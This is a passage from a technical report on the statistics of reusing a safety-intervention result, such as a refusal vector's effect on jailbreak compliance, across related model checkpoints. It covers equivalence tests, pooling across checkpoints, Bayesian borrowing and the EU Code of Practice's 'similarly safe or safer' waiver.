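Let s be the standard error, the square root of this variance. The equivalence test succeeds if the estimated difference is within 0.05 − 1.645s of zero, because 1.645 standard errors cut off 5% of a normal distribution at one end. If the true difference is zero, a 90% chance of success (the test's power) leaves a 5% chance of missing on each side. The allowed range must therefore extend 1.645 standard errors in each direction:

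0.05 − 1.645s = 1.645s, so s = 0.0152

n = 0.33 / 0.0152² ≈ 1,430

B therefore needs about 1,430 prompts per arm, or 2,860 in total. If A's effect comes from an equally noisy test, the two variances add, and each model needs about 2,860 prompts per arm.

The old test is often too small for this. If it used n_A prompts per arm, the new one needs n_B, where

1/n_B = 1/1,430 − 1/n_A

If the old test used 2,000 prompts per arm, the new test needs about 5,000 to reach 90% power. If the old test used 1,430 or fewer per arm, no new test can reach that power, however large, unless the developer also tests A again.

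Singh's planning formula for equivalence tests gives smaller sample sizes. When the true difference is zero, a test can fail to show equivalence because the estimated difference is either too high or too low, but the formula accounts for only one of these. Under a normal approximation, the sample sizes Singh gives for 80% power would provide only about 60%. For the example here, the formula would give 1,130 prompts per arm instead of 1,430.

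The required sample size depends heavily on the margin and the true difference. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 points lowers it from 1,430 to about 360 prompts per arm. With a 5-point margin, a true difference of 2 points instead of zero is only 3 points from the nearer limit, which raises the required sample size to about 3,140 prompts per arm.

These numbers also hold only if the prompts are independent. If 1,500 prompts consist of 15 jailbreak versions of each of 100 harmful requests, they aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the others. In that case, the researcher should resample whole requests when calculating the interval, much as *Safety Under Scaffolding* resamples whole test cases. Adding prompts doesn't average out differences between training seeds, so if the intervention is a round of training and the developer runs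 it once on B, the test measures the effect of that run only.

### What pairing on the same prompts saves

B can answer the same prompts with and without the intervention. Suppose the intervention turns compliance into refusal on 30% of prompts and never does the reverse. The variance per prompt is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, instead of 0.33. If we treat A's effect as exact, the test needs about 910 prompts, each answered twice, for a total of 1,820 responses instead of 2,860.

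Pairing the two models can further reduce the number of prompts needed when both are noisy. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the change in A from the change in B. If the changes differ on 20% of prompts, each time because only one of the models switched to refusing, the variance of these differences is 0.20. About 870 prompts are enough, compared with 2,860 per arm for each model without pairing. Pairing requires access to A or a record of its responses to each prompt. The reduction is largest when the intervention affects the same prompts in both models, which is a sign that they respond alike.

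Singh calculated that pairing compressed models with their originals reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 across 11 groups of benchmarks. The number needed depended on how often the two models disagreed, not on how hard the questions were. The typical pair disagreed on 14% of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on 4.8% in GPQA, a harder science test, so MMLU needed almost three times as many questions. These comparisons measured accuracy rather than the effect of an intervention, and less closely related checkpoints would probably disagree more often. Pairing may therefore reduce the number of questions by less in a safety test.

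### When a one-sided test is enough

If a developer doesn't mind the intervention working better on B than on A, they only need a non-inferiority test showing that B's reduction in harmful compliance is no more than 5 points smaller than A's. With A's effect treated as exact and no pairing, this takes about 1,130 prompts per arm if the true effects are equal, or about 440 if B's true reduction is 3 points larger.

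The developer still needs an equivalence test to use A's effect as an estimate of B's, because an error in either direction then matters. A stronger effect can also be harmful, since a vector that makes B refuse more jailbreaks may also make it refuse more harmless requests. A second non-inferiority test, on harmless prompts, can check for this.

Luo and colleagues used this combination of tests on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Their vector had to make the model state the correct fact more often when the user was wrong, without lowering that rate by 10 points or more when the user was right. The rate rose by 17.2 points when the user was wrong (lower confidence limit 4.7) and by 3.1 points when the user was right (lower limit −6.3). The vector passed both tests, although the results don't rule out a small drop when the user was right.

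If the developer cares only about how often B complies after the intervention, the test doesn't need an arm without the intervention. About 310 prompts are enough to show, with the same error rate and power, that B's compliance rate is below 15% when the true rate is 10%. This test needs far fewer prompts than one with both arms, but it doesn't measure how much the intervention changed B's compliance rate.

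## Pooling results from several checkpoints

Testing a new checkpoint properly can take thousands of prompts, so a developer who has already tested the intervention on related checkpoints will want to use those results too. Their usefulness depends largely on how much the intervention's effect varies between checkpoints, and three or four checkpoints give a poor estimate of that variation.

Suppose an intervention reduced compliance with harmful requests by 30 percentage points in checkpoint A, 26 in B and 12 in C. Each figure has a standard error of 3 points because the number of prompts was limited. Complete pooling assumes that the true effect is the same in all three checkpoints, so the estimates differ only by chance. With no pooling, the estimate for each checkpoint uses only that checkpoint's data. Partial pooling allows the true effects to differ but assumes that they come from a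 common distribution, so the estimate for each checkpoint also draws on the results from the others.

### Exchangeability

Partial pooling depends on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the developer knows nothing that distinguishes the checkpoints' effects. For example, the developer must have no reason to expect a larger effect in one checkpoint or especially similar effects in two of them.

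The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, suggests judging whether values are exchangeable by imagining them without their labels. If the values would help you guess the labels, they aren't exchangeable. A developer shown effects of 30, 26 and 12 might guess that the 12 belongs to the checkpoint that already had extra safety training, since it had less room to improve. In that case the effects aren't exchangeable. The guidance gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule, which doctors would expect to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule.

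The usual remedy is to include the known difference in the statistical model, for example by letting the effect depend on the starting compliance rate. The developer then has to assume only that the remaining differences are exchangeable. The effect may also drift from one release to the next, and *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) notes that an analysis can allow for such trends and for differences between groups. But three checkpoints are too few to estimate both a trend and the variation around it.

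Exchangeable effects can differ widely, for example from 5 to 60 points, as long as nobody could have predicted which checkpoint would have which effect. The untested checkpoint also has to be exchangeable with the tested ones. This is often doubtful, because developers usually want to extrapolate to their newest and most capable model, which is not a random draw from the same population as the models they have tested.

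### The random-effects model

The standard model for partial pooling has two levels:

y_i = θ_i + e_i

θ_i = μ + u_i

Here y_i is the measured effect in checkpoint i, θ_i is its true effect, and μ is the average true effect over all the checkpoints that the sample represents. The error e_i comes from the limited number of prompts and responses, so a larger test reduces its variance s_i², which is the square of the standard error. The deviation u_i has variance τ², which measures how much the true effects differ. Testing more prompts or more checkpoints doesn't reduce τ², though more checkpoints help to estimate it. Setting τ to zero gives complete pooling, and letting it grow without limit gives no pooling.

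In the example, the average effect is 22.7 points and the sample variance of the three results is 89.3. Sampling error accounts for 3² = 9 of that variance, which leaves 80.3 for τ². The estimated standard deviation between checkpoints is therefore √80.3, about 9.0 points.

Complete pooling would ignore this variation and give the average a standard error of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. That is far too small, because results this spread out would occur only about 1 time in 20,000 if the true effects were equal. The random-effects model gives a standard error of √((80.3 + 9)/3), or 5.5 points.

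Medical researchers often wrongly assume that the effect is the same in every study they pool. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews, which summarise evidence from medical studies. None of the 31 had used a random-effects model, which allows the effect to vary between studies, but in 26 of them the effects potentially varied to a moderate or large degree.

The model also gives a revised estimate for each checkpoint. It puts a weight of τ²/(τ² + s²), here 0.90, on the checkpoint's own result and the remaining 0.10 on the average. The revised estimates are 29.3, 25.7 and 13.1 points. They change little because the tests' error is small compared with the differences between checkpoints.

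### Predicting the effect on a new checkpoint

The standard error of 5.5 points describes uncertainty about the average effect, but a developer who wants to extrapolate needs to know how far a single new checkpoint could be from that average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, drew attention to this distinction and proposed a simple prediction interval. For k tested checkpoints it is

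average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is the critical value from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Three checkpoints leave one degree of freedom, for which t is 12.7. The 95% interval is therefore 22.7 ± 12.7 × 10.5, or 22.7 ± 133 points.

That interval runs from −111 to 156 points, which covers every possible effect on a compliance rate (−100 to 100), so three checkpoints alone can't support extrapolation.

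The interval is so wide because three results are too few to estimate τ precisely. If the developer knew that τ was 9.0, the critical value would be 1.96 and the interval would be 22.7 ± 21. But the results are compatible with any τ from about 4 to 59. The standard deviation of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated from three training seeds was similarly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

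Testing a few more checkpoints helps a lot at first. These are the intervals if the estimate of τ stayed at 9.0 and each result still had a standard error of 3 points:

| Checkpoints tested | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±133 |
| 4 | ±44 |
| 5 | ±32 |
| 10 | ±22 |
| 20 | ±19 |
| Unlimited | ±18 |

Beyond about ten checkpoints, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between checkpoints, which further testing of other models can't remove.

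The exact width for small samples is also unreliable. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t distribution an ad hoc adjustment and notes that the interval also assumes normally distributed effects. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) proposes a bootstrap method whose coverage in simulations was close to the intended 95% when the standard interval's was not.

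A Bayesian analysis can produce a narrower interval from the same three results by starting with a prior distribution for τ, which describes the values considered plausible before the test. The width of the interval then depends largely on the prior. Fixing τ at 5 points would give an interval of about ±12, and fixing it at 20 would give about ±45. *Anchors Away* (2026) similarly warns that when medical studies have sparse data, their conclusions can depend more on the exchangeability assumption than on the observations. A prior based on how the effects of similar interventions varied across many other checkpoints would be reasonable, but somebody would first have to measure those effects.

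### Why near-copies add little

Testing more checkpoints helps only if they differ from each other in the ways the new checkpoint might differ from them. Suppose a developer post-trains A's base model four times and measures effects of 29, 30, 31 and 30 points, each with a standard error of 3. These results vary less than sampling error alone would produce, so the estimate of τ is zero and the prediction interval is 30 ± 6.5. Checkpoint C's effect of 12 points is far outside that interval. The formula can't account for differences between base models because the sample contains only one base model.

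The effective number of models measures this problem. It is the number of independent models, each from its own data recipe, that would estimate the average over recipes as precisely as the models tested. Calculating it requires knowing how much of the variance arises at each stage of training. For example, Chang and colleagues found that the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates, the base model for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

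Set the variance of a single model to 1. Averaging four post-trainings of one base model reduces only the seed's share, so the variance of the average is

0.49 + 0.32 + 0.19/4 = 0.86

The effective number is 1/0.86, or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of post-trainings would be worth only 1/0.81, or 1.23 models. Other ways of choosing four models do better:

| Four models tested | Variance of their average | Effective number |
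|---|---|---|
| Four post-trainings of one base model | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Two post-trainings of each of two base models, same recipe | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Four base models from one recipe | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| One model from each of four recipes | 0.25 | 4 |

The effective number depends on what the developer wants to predict. If it is another post-training of the same base model, the four existing post-trained models count as four, because they all share its recipe and base. For a new base model from the same recipe, they count as about 1.4.

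Chang and colleagues' estimates of the shares are imprecise, but this matters little for near-copies. The 95% interval for the seed's share runs from 11% to 37%, which would make four post-trainings equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 independent models. Four base models from one recipe could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.3 to 2.9, because the recipe's share is so uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the shares may differ for effects. Subtracting each model's starting rate could cancel some of the differences between recipes and between base models, leaving the seed with a larger share. If the seed accounted for 60% of the variance in effects, four post-trainings of one base model would be worth 1.8 models instead of 1.2. Estimating the shares for effects would require applying the intervention to several recipes, with several base models per recipe and several post-trainings of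 each base model.

### Representing lineage as nested levels

A nested model extends the random-effects model by splitting the deviation u_i into parts for the recipe, the base model and the post-training run. Two checkpoints from the same base model share the recipe and base-model parts, while two from the same recipe but different base models share only the recipe part. The more of the variance the shared parts account for, the more strongly the checkpoints' effects are correlated.

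Let ρ be the correlation between the true effects in A and in a new checkpoint. If the developer knows μ and τ and has measured an effect y_A in A, the best prediction for the new checkpoint is

μ + ρw(y_A − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

and the variance of the prediction error is τ²(1 − ρ²w). For illustration, take μ as 22.7, τ as 9 and A's result as 30 with a standard error of 3, and suppose that effects have the same variance shares as failure rates:

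| Relationship to A | ρ | Predicted effect on the new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.81 | 28.0 ± 11 |
| Same recipe, different base model | 0.49 | 25.9 ± 16 |
| Different recipe | 0 | 22.7 ± 18 |

Sharing a base model would narrow the 95% interval by about a third, but it would still be too wide to show that two effects differ by less than 5 points.

The nested model assumes exchangeability among recipes, among base models within a recipe, and among post-trainings of the same base model. It usually also assumes that effects vary by the same amount within every recipe. It needs training records rather than a similarity score, so its main weakness is that those records can be wrong. For example, if two pretraining runs used the same seed and a developer recorded them as a single base model, the prediction from one run to the other would be too precise.

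### Letting correlation fall with distance

A similarity measure can distinguish between checkpoints more finely than lineage. One option is to set the correlation between two checkpoints' effects to

ρ = exp(−d/ℓ)

where d is the distance between them, based on their behaviour or activations, and ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls. Effects in identical checkpoints (d = 0) have a correlation of 1, and those in very distant ones have a correlation near 0. The formula assumes that checkpoints the measure places close together respond alike, and that the correlation falls at the same rate everywhere.

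If the measure is unrelated to the intervention, enough data would push ℓ towards zero, and the analysis would reduce to the ordinary random-effects model. A few checkpoints don't provide enough data for this, so the developer's choice of ℓ determines the result.

Suppose a badly chosen measure leads the developer to use a correlation of 0.9 between A and the new checkpoint when the true correlation is 0.3. With the same figures as before, the predicted effect is 28.6 points, with a 95% interval of ±9.2. That interval is based on a prediction error with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but the true standard deviation is 10.0, so the interval would contain the true effect only about 64% of the time. The developer would do better to ignore A and predict the average of 22.7, for which the error has a standard deviation of 9.

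The developer has to estimate how similarity scores relate to the correlation between an intervention's effects, using checkpoints where both are known. The developer should not use the score directly as the correlation, because a CKA of 0.84, for example, doesn't mean that the effects have a correlation of 0.84.

Medical statisticians have developed related methods. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, reviewed 218 ways of using trial results from one group of patients to help estimate a treatment's effect in another. One method arranges regions in a tree and shares information between them according to how they cluster. Another uses pairwise similarities between diseases, calculated from the estimated treatment effects. An equivalent for checkpoints could help to pool results from tested checkpoints, but it couldn't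 measure how similar an untested checkpoint is to them. Wang and colleagues found no agreed way to measure the similarity of two populations.

### Giving earlier results less weight

A developer with a small test of the new checkpoint can combine it with the earlier results while giving those results less weight. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For a normally distributed estimate, this is the same as multiplying the earlier sample size by *a*. If *a* is 0.25, an earlier test on 2,000 prompts counts as 500. If there are several earlier checkpoints, *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version with a separate power for each source, so a checkpoint closer to the new one could receive more weight.

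A commensurate prior instead models the difference between the two true effects. It assumes that the new checkpoint's effect is centred on A's, with a standard deviation η that describes how far apart the two might be. This adds η² to the variance of A's result when it is used to estimate the new checkpoint's effect. If effects vary between unrelated checkpoints with a standard deviation of 9 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 9√2, or about 12.7 points. This is a natural choice for η when there is no evidence of similarity.

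Suppose a small test shows an effect of 12 points on the new checkpoint, with a standard error of 6. A's effect is still 30 points. The table shows the combined estimate, with its standard error in brackets, for A's original test and for one with a hundred times as many prompts:

| How A's result enters | A's standard error is 3 | A's standard error is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12.0 (6.0) | 12.0 (6.0) |
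| Commensurate prior, η = 12.7 | 15.1 (5.5) | 15.3 (5.4) |
| Power prior, a = 0.25 | 21.0 (4.2) | 29.8 (0.6) |
| In full | 26.4 (2.7) | 30.0 (0.3) |

The larger test of A hardly changes the commensurate estimate, because a more precise result for A doesn't make the new checkpoint more similar to A. With the power prior, the larger test overwhelms the new checkpoint's own result. Wang and colleagues warn about this, because a fixed power discounts the earlier data by the same fraction however much of it there is.

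The two methods can be made to agree when there is one earlier checkpoint. Wang and colleagues give the power that matches a random-effects model as

a = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/s²)

When τ is 9 and s is 3, a is 1/19, so A's test should count as if it had only about 5% of its prompts. Setting a to 0.9 because the similarity score is 0.9 would be justified here only if τ were about 0.7 points.

Some methods adjust the weight on the old result according to how well the new result agrees with it. A mixture prior might give a 50% probability that A's result applies in full to the new checkpoint, and a 50% probability that the new effect comes from a wide distribution (centred on 30 points with a standard deviation of 30). After the small test shows an effect of 12 points, the probability that A's result applies falls to 13%, and the combined estimate is 14.5 points.

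This protects against a clear conflict, but a small test can miss one. If the true effect is 12 points and the test comes out two standard errors too high, at 24, the probability that A's result applies rises to 76% and the combined estimate is 27.7, which is further from the truth than the test result alone. The FDA guidance recommends repeating the analysis with different amounts of borrowing to see whether the conclusion changes. In this example, using A's result in full would give 28.8 points and ignoring it would give 24, so that check would not reveal that the true effect is only 12.

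## Deciding to reuse, discount or repeat a safety test

A developer with an untested checkpoint can reuse an older result as it stands, discount it and add a small test, or repeat the whole test. The choice depends on how likely the older result is to mislead, how much harm that would do, and what a new test would cost.

Let p be the probability that the intervention works too poorly on the new checkpoint, L the cost of deploying the checkpoint anyway, and C the cost of a test that would reveal the problem in time to fix it. Testing is worthwhile when

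pL > C

We can estimate p for the earlier example, in which the intervention lowered checkpoint A's compliance with harmful requests by 30 points and true effects across checkpoints average 22.7 points with a standard deviation of 9. Suppose the developer needs a reduction of at least 25 points.

| Relationship to A | Assumed correlation between effects | Probability that the effect is below 25 points | Test if L is more than |
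|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.99 | 9% | 11 × C |
| Same base model | 0.81 | 30% | 3.3 × C |
| Same recipe, different base model | 0.49 | 45% | 2.2 × C |
| Different recipe | 0 | 60% | 1.7 × C |

The correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for effects. Even the near-copy has a 9% chance of falling short, mostly because A's result has a standard error of 3 points.

Running a thousand prompts through a model and an automatic judge usually costs very little compared with the losses from releasing a model that helps people do harm. For such tests, L is probably far more than 11 times C, so the developer should test even a near-copy. Similarity matters more to the decision when a test takes weeks of expert work.

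A developer can skip the test if no plausible result would change the decision. For a checkpoint with the same base model, the 95% prediction interval for the reduction in compliance runs from about 17 to 39 percentage points. If the checkpoint starts at 40% compliance, the smallest reduction in that interval would leave it at about 23%. The developer might accept that rate if a separate filter blocks most harmful requests before they reach the model.

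### Four relatives of one tested checkpoint

Suppose the intervention is a refusal vector the developer built from A's activations, and adding it lowers A's compliance with jailbreaks from 40% to 10%. The recommendations below are inferences from the evidence on failures, effects and transfer, and no study has tested them as a procedure. The sample sizes use the earlier assumptions, including a 90% chance of success. Those for comparing effects also assume that the effect in A is known exactly.

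#### A new post-training seed

The developer post-trains A's base model again with the examples in a different order. Matching hashes can prove that the two checkpoints share a base model, and such checkpoints fail on nearly the same prompts. Their activation coordinates are probably close enough for the vector to work without a map between them.

This evidence doesn't establish how large the effect will be. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the seed could shift the effect of fine-tuning by 9 points. The smallest adequate test is to add A's vector at A's layer and strength, then check that compliance is acceptable. With about 310 jailbreak prompts, the developer can show that compliance is below 15% if the true rate is 10%. The developer should also use a set of harmless prompts to check for excessive refusal. If both results are good, the developer can reasonably keep A's layer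 and strength without searching again.

If the intervention were a round of safety training instead of a vector, this test would cover only one run of it.

#### A narrow fine-tune

Now suppose the developer trains A further on customer-service conversations. Weight comparisons can confirm the ancestry, and CKA on general questions may be very high, but neither shows whether the fine-tuning changed the model's refusals. It may well have, since fine-tuning on even harmless general instructions made Fraser and colleagues' models more harmful.

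The fine-tune may therefore no longer start from 40%, so the test needs responses both with and without the vector. If the true effects are equal, about 720 prompts, each answered both ways, can show that the reduction is at most 5 points smaller than A's. Some of the harmful requests should concern the subject of the fine-tuning, because that is where the model's answers have probably changed most. The developer should also repeat the harmless prompts.

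#### A quantised copy

A quantised copy has the strongest similarity evidence of the four, because its weights are A's weights stored at lower precision. The developer can also run both models on the same prompts and compare their responses. But even when overall agreement is high, the copy may comply with some requests that A refused.

The test should therefore be run with the vector switched on, and should count how many prompts change from refusal to compliance and how many change the other way. If the two models disagree on 4% of prompts, with equal numbers of changes each way, about 860 prompts can rule out a 2-point rise in compliance. This test compares compliance rates with the vector on, not how much the vector changes compliance in each model. That is enough if the developer will always deploy the copy with the vector.

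#### A new pretraining run on the same data

The older result is least useful when the new model comes from a separate training run. The prompts that defeat models from separate runs overlap much less than those that defeat checkpoints from the same run, even when the separate runs share a recipe and a seed. A's steering vector also can't be reliably reused in the new model without a mapping between the two models' activation spaces. Building a new vector is easy, since 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were nearly enough in Armstrong and colleagues' study, but the best layer and strength may have changed.

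The developer should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts, then repeat the original experiment on another set, including random vectors of matched size. If the only worry is a weaker effect, the repeat needs about 720 prompts, each answered with and without the vector. Showing that the effect is within 5 points of A's in either direction takes about 910. The developer can still use A's result to estimate the effect when planning the test. Supporting any claim about the data recipe as a whole requires testing several base models.

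### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation already lets developers reduce some testing on the basis of similarity between models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, and the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the date it starts enforcing them with fines. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, contains a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models.

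The provision applies to one systemic risk at a time. Systemic risks are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, and signatories must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For the risk in question, the developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

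- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, has received the report.
- The developer can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

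The new model must then pass three comparisons with it:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

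The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

Samwald and colleagues exempt the developer of a qualifying model from having independent outsiders evaluate it before release, giving such evaluators free access afterwards, and publishing a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

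The developer must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the AI Office. It must also test its safety measures, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and the testing must be more thorough the more its case for release depends on them. The developer therefore can't use the provision to assume that refusal training works on a new model because it worked on the reference model.

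If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it had skipped.

### Writing up the comparison

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the provision into its own rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template and warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. An entry for a new pretraining run, with invented details, could look like this:

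| Part of the template | Example entry for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Checkpoint A; full assessment complete, risk acceptable, report sent to the AI Office |
| Risk scenarios | Same scenarios as for A, none added |
| Capabilities | At or below A's score on all six cyber benchmarks |
| Other changes | New pretraining run; same architecture, tools and intended use; refusal vector rebuilt and retested |
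| Reduced work | No external evaluation for this risk; shorter report |
| Continuing work | Light tests, monitoring, full assessment of every risk where the model doesn't qualify |

The result of a confirmatory test belongs in the template's "other changes" line. The template covers differences in safety measures only in general terms, so a developer could fill in that line by stating that both models had the same refusal training. Reporting the measured effect of that training on each model would be much more informative.

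METR listed light tests among the optional reductions in the August 2025 version of its template. The November version requires the developer to run them even for qualifying models. The template also calls for light tests after each phase of post-training, which would cover a new seed or fine-tune.

Commission guidelines quoted by METR treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model with new post-training, a fine-tune and probably a quantised copy would therefore count as versions of a model the developer has already assessed, while a new pretraining run would produce a new model. Under the Code, a developer can keep earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" for versions of the same model, but must update its report if further post-training causes material changes.

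This legal boundary fits the evidence on which prompts defeat a model, since checkpoints with the same base model tend to be defeated by the same prompts. It fits the evidence on the effects of later training less well. Lu and colleagues found that branches of one pretraining run can respond quite differently to the same later training, so belonging to the same legal model is a weak reason to skip a test.

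### What the benchmark comparison can support

Because benchmarks measure capability levels rather than effects, a new model that does no better than A on a good range of cyber tasks probably offers attackers no more help than A would without its safety measures. The new model's safety measures could still be less effective than A's.

Two of Lu and colleagues' branches would probably have looked equivalent on a short list of benchmarks, yet the same preference training reduced refusal by 8.2 points more in one than in the other. Comparing the branches' designs wouldn't have helped much either, because a developer would have known that their final data differed but not how much this mattered. However, these models were far smaller than those the Code covers.

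There is still a good case for testing similar models less, because full external evaluation of every minor release could leave less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and some developers release several models a year. Qualified external evaluators are scarce enough that the Code has a fallback for developers who search and find none. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say they drafted it for about 5 to 15 developers. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

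The main objection is that the waiver removes the outside evaluators who might find differences the developer doesn't know about. The comparison of designs covers only known differences, and a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer. The first condition for a reference model is also lenient, because a model released before July 2025 can meet it without the full assessment. And it is unclear whether a model that qualified through the waiver can serve as the next reference. If it can, a series of minor capability gains could add up to a material one.

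The waiver seems reasonable when the new model is clearly less capable and the case for releasing it depends on that. When the case depends on refusal training or another safety measure, a short external test of that measure would answer much of the objection and take much less work than a full evaluation. This is also an inference from the evidence on effects, not part of the Code.

There is little official guidance on the provision. The AI Office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts, but the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, updated on 20 July 2026, don't discuss this provision. A meeting with signatories that month covered monitoring after release, competition from unsafe models, and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

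Outsiders can't easily tell which developers rely on the provision. Developers give the justification in a report to the AI Office, and they don't have to publish a summary of that report if the model qualifies. Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 3.8 Flash has a similar form, but it concerns the thresholds in the company's own framework.

### What to report

Someone who reuses or discounts a safety result should give readers enough detail to check the reasoning. The evidence suggests including:

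- The claimed effect and the margin, for example "the vector lowers compliance with jailbreaks by 30 points, and by no less than 25 on the new checkpoint". The report should state when the developer chose the margin and whether the claim concerns an effect or only a final rate.
- The lineage of both checkpoints, with hashes of the base weights, the data recipe, the seeds, every later stage of training and the numerical precision.
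- The similarity measure, with its prompts, layer, token position and baseline, and its record of predicting this intervention's effect on models that had no part in choosing the measure.
- Whether the developer carried the intervention over or repeated it, and how it chose the layer and strength.
- The controls, including the effect of random vectors of matched size and the rate of refusal on harmless prompts.
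- The confirmatory result, with the number of independent prompts, the judge's error rate and a confidence interval. If there was no test, the report should say so and explain why no plausible result would have changed the decision.
- The changes that void the claim, such as further training, a different base model, lower precision, a new chat format, a new kind of attack or a correction to A's result.

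Signatories to the Code can already record the last item in their model reports, which must list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold (Samwald et al.). If a developer deliberately changes the model in a way that brings about one of those conditions, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version.
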